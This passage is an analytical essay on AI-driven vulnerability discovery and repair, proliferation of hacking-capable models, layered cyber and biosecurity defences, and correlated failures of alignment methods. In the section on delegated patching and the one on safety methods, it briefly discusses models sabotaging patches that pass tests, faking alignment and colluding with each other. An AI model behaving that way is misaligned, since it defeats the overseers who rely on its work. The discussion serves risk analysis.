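VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 repairs, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. Both numbers come from Anthropic's website. The 629 is the dashboard's count of all reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The 217 is the number of findings labelled "fixed" in the ledger, a separate list of 7,349 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, treats the 217 as part of the 629.

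The ledger is meant to keep Anthropic honest about findings it can't yet describe. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the full details of the flaw. Once the secrecy deadline passes, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't been changed. Many of the 7,349 entries are still only hashes, although VulnCheck describes them all as public.

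VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. Their number rose from two to about 1,670 between September and November, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in its ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its analysis with an advertisement, as KIberblick points out, so it has some interest in an unflattering result.

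Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's. Anthropic's count is the better estimate, but it helps Glasswing's reputation less than it might seem to, because most of the flaws had no known fix by either count.

VulnCheck identified 442 entries that credit Anthropic in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. This could mean that defenders got to the flaws before attackers did, as the project intended, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. If the second explanation is right, a good method of choosing which flaws to repair would save more labour than a better method of finding them.

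The US government is trying to coordinate those choices. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a Treasury-managed centre that collects reports of flaws found with AI and decides which patches are most urgent. Other agencies, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure contribute. The centre will also use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. A shared list could spare maintainers duplicate reports of the same bug, but somebody still has to write each patch.

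### The arithmetic of human review

Suppose that dealing with one flaw used to take one unit of work, and that people must still do a share h of it. AI does the remaining 1 − h, and does it a times as fast. The total work then falls from 1 to h + (1 − h)/a, so the gain in speed is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

This is Amdahl's law, which Gwern Branwen applied to slow human overseers. If humans still do 10% of the work and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the whole process becomes about nine times as fast.

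| Share that people must do (h) | AI 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A much more capable model moves the process to the right along a row, which soon achieves very little. At a human share of 10%, making the AI another ten times faster raises the gain only from 9.2 to 9.9. Cutting the human share to 1% raises it to 50. (Nobody has measured h for software repair, and it surely differs from one project to the next.)

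False alarms add to the human work. If a fraction p of the reports are valid, people have to read 1/p reports for every real flaw. At the outside firms' rate of 94.2%, that is barely more than one. Stenberg had settled 25 of the curl reports and confirmed six, or about four reports read for each real flaw. At that rate, the gain in the example falls from 9.2 to about 2.3 if all the human work consists of reading reports. A model that finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms can therefore slow defenders down.

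The formula assumes a fixed amount of human labour, but money can buy more. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and each patch takes two full weeks of work, the fund would pay for roughly 4,400 patches, almost exactly the number of reported flaws that had no known patch in November. The estimate is crude, because two weeks is how long a patch takes to appear, which may include only a few hours of work. A newcomer also can't easily replace the one person who understands a project's code. Still, the estimate suggests that the backlog is not hopelessly large compared with what AI companies can afford.

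There are two ways to reduce the human share of the work. One is to make checking faster. A claimed flaw is easy to check if it comes with an input that reliably crashes the program, and a patch is easier to check if the project has thorough tests. The other is to delegate authority, for example by letting AI install any patch that passes the tests. This saves more time but is riskier. Tests rarely cover everything a program should do, and a model with aims of its own could write patches that pass them but introduce a new weakness. A model that repaired most of the world's open-source software would have many opportunities to do this.

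### Where repairs have kept up

Some organizations have repaired flaws about as quickly as AI could find them. In early 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then tested Mythos Preview and found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Mozilla employs people who know the code, has its own tests, and can send updates directly to its users.

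Businesses that repair their own code have been fast too. Anthropic's customers used its Claude Security product, running the weaker Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in Anthropic's open-source programme. The comparison is unfair, since the customers may have fixed many trivial flaws and Anthropic does not give the number of companies. But the customers used a weaker model, so something other than capability must explain much of the difference. Anthropic attributes it to these companies being able to change their code without going through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has done the same with its own code.

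Open-source projects can do better when they receive fewer reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. KIberblick runs a small service that checks each finding and attaches evidence the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick is describing its own product, and the flaws may be easier ones. The result still fits the arithmetic, because maintainers do little work on each report and almost none of it is wasted. Other people must spend time checking the reports beforehand, and KIberblick acknowledges that this limits how many it can send.

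In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without any human help. According to results announced in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

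Those systems were built on much weaker models than defenders have now, so the results probably understate what full automation could do technically. But the competition made checking unusually easy, because the organizers knew where the planted flaws were and could test the patches automatically, and no business depended on the programs continuing to run. The challenge showed that a machine can do the whole job where good tests exist. Most of the software on Anthropic's list has no such tests, and writing them may be one of the most useful things defensive AI could do.

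### Replacing code instead of patching it

Repairing flaws one by one is slow, and nobody knows how many remain. An alternative is to remove the conditions that produce them. About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space a program has set aside. Rust, a newer programming language, prevents most of these errors by rejecting programs that might contain them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android to 24% over five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in such languages.

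Google mostly left its old code alone, since rewriting it by hand would have taken too long. Rewriting takes much less work with AI, and DARPA's TRACTOR research programme aims to translate old C code into Rust automatically. Reviewers can compare the original and the translation by running both on the same inputs, which takes less work than reading every line. But some old programs behave in odd ways that other software depends on, and a cleaner translation may break that software.

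Formal verification goes further. Programmers specify precisely what the code should do, and a machine checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, published in 2009, took about 20 person-years, more labour than most other projects could consider. By 2026, AI had written much longer machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so labour should become far less of an obstacle.

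Verification suits supervised AI well because nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it. One of the worst flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. This was a logic error rather than a memory error, so translating the code into Rust might have preserved it, but trying to prove the code correct against a good specification would have exposed it.

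A proof protects only against what the specification covers, which doesn't include faulty hardware, stolen passwords or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Verified replacement software also has to be installed on the old machines in power stations and hospitals, and owners may keep those machines for decades. Rewriting and verifying software could greatly reduce the number of flaws over several years, but probably not within a lag of a few months.

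### Whether defenders had enough time

A defence based on going first works if

time to find + time to check + time to fix + time to install < time until attackers have a similar model.

The right side is the proliferation lag plus the time attackers need to start using the model. The condition has to hold for the flaws attackers will choose, so meeting it on average is not enough.

Defenders got Mythos Preview on 7 April. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important tests, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports, but OpenAI restricted who could use its most capable version for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while security partners tested it. Anyone could then download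 the model, which ended the defenders' head start after about 20 weeks.

How closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the test. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Complete attacks are harder, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 managed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Attackers who relied on GLM-5.3 alone would therefore have gained most of Mythos Preview's ability to exploit a flaw, but less of its ability to carry out a whole operation.

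Twenty weeks is not very long to find a flaw, fix it and get the patch installed. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit rating company Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If most of those three months is users' delay in installing patches, fixing and installing together take about 15 weeks. Defenders would then have had five weeks to find, confirm and report each flaw.

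Mozilla could meet that deadline, and so could a company repairing its own code, but the open-source programme as a whole did not. Even if every patch maintainers had released by November fixed a flaw reported before 22 May, almost 1,000 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them were duplicates or false alarms, since most had been sent without being checked. But many real flaws were still unpatched when GLM-5.3 arrived, and Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about all the ones it had confirmed.

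Anthropic has concluded that secrecy no longer protects an unpatched flaw for long. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, before it makes a serious flaw public, and 45 days for other flaws, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime, but Anthropic is now seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

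The shorter deadline is probably right for well-staffed projects, which may work faster when they know that publication is coming. It could hurt projects run by one tired volunteer. If the volunteer can't write a patch in 30 days, every attacker can learn from the published report where to look, even without AI. The length of the deadline matters less than Anthropic's promises to include patches where it can and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

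Attacks increased in the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). Many of these are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026).

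The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but there is little evidence of a direct connection. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and a model that runs on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with its developer, so one would expect a lack of attributions whether or not attackers had used it.

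The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is encouraging about capability, since the attackers were mostly not using flaws that only a superhuman researcher could have found. It is less encouraging about defence, because organizations already knew what to do and had not done it. A better model for finding flaws would have changed little.

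Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and shouldn't have to depend on a few closed companies. Fasano and colleagues, who criticized GLM-5.3's safeguards, also accept that the model's capabilities can help defenders. But attackers have an advantage because they don't need a person to approve each attempt. They can try a hundred exploits and keep the one that works, while a defender who installs a bad patch may bring down the company's own systems.

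Failed attempts are also becoming cheap enough for an attacker to afford many of them. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

### A flaw that no single maintainer can patch

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which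 is designed to resist future quantum computers.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

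A weak algorithm is harder for human institutions to deal with than an ordinary bug, because it may be built into thousands of products and two computers can communicate only if both support its replacement. Both companies now plan to finish moving to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Most other organizations will take longer, no matter how good the AI that helps them is.

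The discovery also shows how quickly two developers can reach the same result. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may do so without telling a government. We can't use the usual lag between closed and open models to estimate how long that will take, because both models that found the weaknesses were unreleased. But defenders have some advantages, since the replacement standards already exist and the companies disclosed the problem before anyone is known to have exploited it. Supervised AI could speed up the search for places where old algorithms are still in use, and people could review each change before making it.

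### Responding to an intrusion

A patch can usually wait a day for somebody to read the code, but an intrusion may not leave that much time. The security company CrowdStrike measured how long criminals took to move from the first computer they entered to another on the same network. According to its 2025 *Global Threat Report*, the average in 2024 was 48 minutes, which could be long enough for an alert analyst to interrupt the attack, but the fastest case took 51 seconds, which is too short for an analyst to respond.

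AI speeds up the work between human decisions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work and at its peak made several requests a second. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers gave up some control for speed, but they could tolerate more mistakes than their victims could.

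People can stay in charge of a defence without approving every response during an attack. An organization can decide in advance which signs will trigger which actions, such as disconnecting one laptop or cancelling a stolen login. The system can then act without further approval, but only within that very narrow range.

How narrow the range should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and D the damage that an immediate response would prevent if the alarm is real. Acting at once is better than waiting for a person when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, or

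p > C / (C + D).

Suppose disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $100 and stopping a real intruder saves $10,000. The machine should then disconnect the laptop when the probability of an intrusion is above about 1%. Suppose also that disconnecting a hospital's whole network costs $2 million if the alarm is false and saves $3 million if it is real. The threshold is then 40%, which many alarms will not reach. A hospital would also have to count the danger to patients, which could make the threshold much higher.

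The calculation favours many small, reversible actions over one drastic one. A disconnection that ends after 30 minutes unless a person renews it has a low C and gives the analyst time to investigate. Staff can test such rules in exercises and withdraw the ones that cause trouble.

The rule also assumes that attackers cannot manipulate p. An attacker who knows the triggers may set them off deliberately, so that the hospital's own defences shut it down. The attacker may also take over the defensive system. Investigators found that the hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element in the attack. The tool would have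 been more valuable to the hackers if it had been given more authority.

Mistakes can be just as damaging as hijacking when one company's software has privileged access to many computers. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, with no attacker involved. Sending the update to a small group first would have revealed the problem and delayed the full release only briefly. The same precaution would work for automatic patches and most automatic responses, though a fast-moving attack might spread during the test.

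Pre-authorized responses are a good way to contain ordinary intrusions, and they need no more capability than defenders already have. They work less well against an attack that nobody anticipated, because no rule will fit it. The defender must then choose between acting late and letting a machine make a decision that no person has considered. Separate networks, offline backups and manual ways to run essential services all reduce the harm from acting late.

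## When many partial defences add up

An offline backup is useful because an attacker who gets past every other protection still can't destroy it. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for arranging several partial protections so that an attack must get past all of them. This suits the acute risk period because no single layer has to be very good, so perhaps none needs an especially capable AI. How well it works depends on how often the layers fail together and how many attacks they face.

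### The arithmetic of layers

If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all n of them with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule and points out that people recommend layers without working out how much protection each one adds. The 0.1% figure assumes that the layers fail independently, and it could be much higher if attacks that get past one layer tend to get past the others.

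A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several protections at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that defeats all three layers. That shared cause lets through 1% of attacks, and independent failures add less than 0.1%. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently.

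| Layers, each missing 10% of attacks | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In the last column, going from three layers to five adds almost no protection. Defenders in that position should find and remove the shared cause of failure before adding another layer.

A small chance of failure becomes large if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A bank can live with an occasional theft, but a single engineered pandemic may be too many. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 attempts to 1% requires a success rate of about 0.001% per attempt. Five independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would achieve this, but if 1% of each layer's failures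 were shared by all five, the total risk would be about 64%.

These figures treat every attempt as an independent chance of success. If the shared weakness is fixed, identical attacks will all succeed or all fail, so repeating one gains nothing. Attackers who vary their methods are in effect searching for the weakness, and a downloaded model lets them do much of that searching in private.

Defenders can also reduce the number of attempts. Barak (2025) argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention, because an attacker trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model that refuses needs to succeed only once but has to avoid detection every time. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the attacker arrested. An attacker who never gives up then has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before being caught. Detection works well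 against criminals who use a company's model while the company monitors it, but much less well against a hostile state or someone who practises on a private computer.

### Whether more investment favours the defender

AI gives both attackers and defenders more labour. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Older definitions often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack could just overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million could just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers can walk around the shorter wall.

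Their model of software flaws shows the effect. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to nine when each side finds 90, and to zero when they find them all. Greater investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

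Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, the defender must be able to defend every point fully, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps at lower levels of spending, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to defend every point fully. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred.

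The later stage of the pattern is less comforting when a single success is catastrophic. Suppose both sides have found 99 of the 100 flaws. The attacker has just under one usable flaw on average, but there is a 99% chance that it has found the one flaw the defender missed. The defender therefore gets almost no protection from catastrophe until it has found every flaw. The model also ignores the new flaws that real programmers keep adding.

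If attackers and defenders search with similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours defence. Anthropic has observed that researchers increasingly rediscover one another's bugs, which suggests that the overlap is growing, though it helps only those who install the patches in time.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions still suggest what to look for. A good respirator protects its wearer even against a new virus, so defence can be strong at each point. The difficulty is protecting enough people and rooms.

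### Several threats at once

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is fairly optimistic about the balance overall. He argues that the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present army could have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today the country is poor and isolated. As long as well-behaved AI systems have far more computing power than hostile ones, he expects the well-behaved systems to discover dangerous technologies first, giving people time to prepare.

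A commenter on his essay replied, much as Tyre argues, that AI might compress a century of progress into five years and produce many lethal technologies, and that defenders would have to survive them all. A 95% chance of surviving each of ten independent threats gives only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. Adding layers of defence against one threat multiplies together the small chances that each one fails, but the risks from different threats add up, so even excellent protection of computer networks doesn't protect a city from a new disease.

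Barak answered that attackers do not have an infinite advantage, and that defenders with overwhelming resources should be able to hold them off. The commenter accepted that most threats have some possible defence, but gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825, which people could not have stopped because they could not have built the necessary technology in a few years. The commenter's point seems stronger, because having more computing power than an attacker does not help if the defence takes longer to build than the attack.

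*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) proposes combining separate defences for computers, biology and physical infrastructure with broader safety measures. It warns that defensive AI is at a legal disadvantage because its owners need permission to enter other people's buildings and networks, while attackers enter without it.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* for deliberately speeding up the technologies that help defenders. The abbreviation stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure computers, developed without giving one authority control over everybody's safety. He distrusts central protectors because they can themselves be dangerous. His approach is nearly the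 opposite of the policing and global governance that Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) tests the idea against the AI Futures Project's scenario of a race to superhuman AI. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

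He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and each case causes roughly 12 to 18 more in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would be about enough to stop it.

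Multiplying the factors assumes that the measures reach everyone. Suppose each one covers only half of all transmission, independently of the others. The three factors shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the total falls from 18 to about 2.9. If all three cover the same half, perhaps because only rich countries install them, the total is only 1.9. Raising coverage therefore matters far more than making any of the measures work better.

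Buterin thinks a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he does not promise that people would win. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position. His defences work only if the strongest AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot hack all the defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they need no defences.

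Surprise is a serious problem for this argument. The AI in the scenario waits until robots have transformed the economy, but a real attacker could strike before the second-strongest AI had finished its work. Deterrence would not stop a terrorist who wanted to die, or an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon. An attacker may also need only one laboratory, while defenders need access to millions of buildings whose owners have to agree, and somebody has to pay. (Cleaner air at least has a benefit in ordinary years, because it should also reduce colds and flu.)

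Buterin's argument works only if the second-strongest AI is close behind the strongest and on humanity's side. He accepts this, and concludes that letting one developer get far ahead is itself dangerous. But if capabilities spread widely enough to equip many defenders, attackers will have them too. Whether spreading them is worthwhile depends on the balance between attack and defence in each domain, and it looks more worthwhile for software than for biology.

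Buterin considers short timelines the most compelling objection to his programme, because defenders may not have time to build all the defences if superhuman AI is only a few years away. He would first make people legally liable for harm from AI, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to restrain AI capability by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years.

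### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. This is the same period as the proliferation lag, viewed as time for society to prepare. A buffer of four to seven months, the recent lag for cyberattack capabilities, is long enough to repair well-maintained software but too short to refit the ventilation in a country's schools.

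A long buffer does not guarantee that people will use it. Barak gives the example of MD5, an algorithm for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He also doubts there will be a clear gap, after expert AI researchers arrive and before powerful AI agents are widely used, in which the researchers could make the agents safe. He thinks people have to build the defences beforehand.

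A buffer is therefore best used to adjust defences that already exist. Work on general protections that are slow to build has to begin before anyone knows exactly which capability will make them necessary.

### Engineered pandemics

Biology is the hardest test of layered defence, because a disease spreads by itself after a single release. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) says scientists have shown that AI can help produce new viruses, and calls for a layered defence before anyone demonstrates an effective weapon. There is already some evidence of bad intentions. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made public five attempts to get Claude's help with strengthening a pathogen or toxin, all by people who concealed which country they were in. Anthropic's monitoring does not cover anyone who runs an open model privately.

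Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, sort the defences by whether they delay an attack, detect it, withstand it or combat the disease. They argue that AI speeds up attackers more than defenders, because physical protection does not get cheaper as fast as computing does. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should give at least as much attention to how AI can expand biological defences. Both may be right, since AI helps much more with some defences than with others.

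**Synthesis screening.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI can weaken this check by redesigning a harmful protein so that it looks unfamiliar. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern and that existing screening tools missed many of the results. After developers updated the tools, the new versions caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

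Supervised AI does well here because software can hold a suspicious order automatically while a person investigates. A day's delay does little harm to an honest customer, so more autonomy would add almost nothing. The main limit is regulation. Suppose four-fifths of suppliers screen their orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. Someone placing a dangerous order with a random supplier would succeed about 22% of the time, and someone who knows which suppliers don't screen would succeed every time. Legally requiring the remaining fifth to screen would reduce the risk far more than improving the model.

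**Early detection.** Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travellers. Buterin notes that ordinary PCR tests look for known sequences, so finding a new virus requires broader methods. AI can help pick out an unfamiliar sequence among billions of harmless fragments and judge whether somebody engineered it. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm three weeks earlier means that 1/128 as many people are infected when the response begins.

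The system can raise the alarm by itself, but only officials can close an airport or open a stockpile, and they may hesitate after a few false alarms. Somebody also has to pay for constant sequencing during years when nothing happens. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring failed. It also discusses attribution, or identifying who made a weapon, as a deterrent. Attribution could reduce the number of attempts, at least by states and others who fear retaliation.

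**Protective equipment.** AI can improve the fit of masks and predict where people will need them, but it can't do much if too few are in stock. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that a severe pandemic might require. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of a pandemic. They would also work against airborne diseases that emerged after the government bought them. Building this stockpile doesn't depend on autonomous AI, and it depends little on how much AI improves over the next year.

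**Air treatment.** Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps protect people who take no precautions of their own. The evidence so far supports a much smaller effect than Buterin's fourfold estimate. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes. Their main analysis found no significant effect on respiratory infections, and a secondary analysis found a reduction of about 12%. The lamps were in shared areas, so residents could still infect one another elsewhere. More lamps might do much better, but the trial shows how small the effect of partial coverage can be. AI could help design installations for individual buildings, but electricians would still have to install them and building codes would have to require them.

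Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators authorized it 11 months later. AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. AI might save more time by planning trials or improving production, but volunteers' immune systems would still take weeks to respond and factories would still have to make the doses. Regulators could shorten the process by approving in advance a general method of making vaccines. Vaccine development also depends on political support, which can disappear. In August 2025, the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

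These layers would not all fail for the same reasons. An engineered virus with an unfamiliar sequence might get past both screening and monitoring, because both depend on recognizing it as dangerous. A respirator works even if the virus goes unrecognized, so it complements screening better than a second sequence database would. But nearly all the layers depend on public money and public trust, and a government that neglects one layer will probably neglect others. Improvements in AI will not remove this common cause of failure.

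Byrnes's case for defenders that act without permission is weak here, because the slow parts are factories, construction and law. A supervised system could do most of the scientific work, and people would have time to check it, but the danger is that they will start too late.

### Whether AI safety methods fail together

Defences that use AI also depend on that AI doing what people want. Developers now combine several methods to ensure this, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the methods would fail independently. If they did, ten methods that each failed 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

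Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions in which they might fail. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of these conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

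Training on AI ratings and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one also have these five weaknesses, plus a sixth, which is that the AI systems involved might collude. All three methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but combining them adds little protection against the weaknesses they share.

Other combinations look better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only weakness these two share is dangerous behaviour in new situations. Bengio's Scientist AI avoids that weakness, but it has a high "safety tax", meaning developers would have to accept a less capable system or higher costs, which a company in a race may refuse to do.

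Dung and Mai's analysis is useful, but it gives no probabilities, and two methods that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which may fail for different reasons. Some of the judgements are uncertain too. For iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI helpers, Dung and Mai warn of deception and collusion in the text but mark the method as safe from both in their summary table.

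Experiments confirm that AI systems make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors become more alike as capability rises. If people use one model to check another, the checks may therefore become less independent as people rely on them more.

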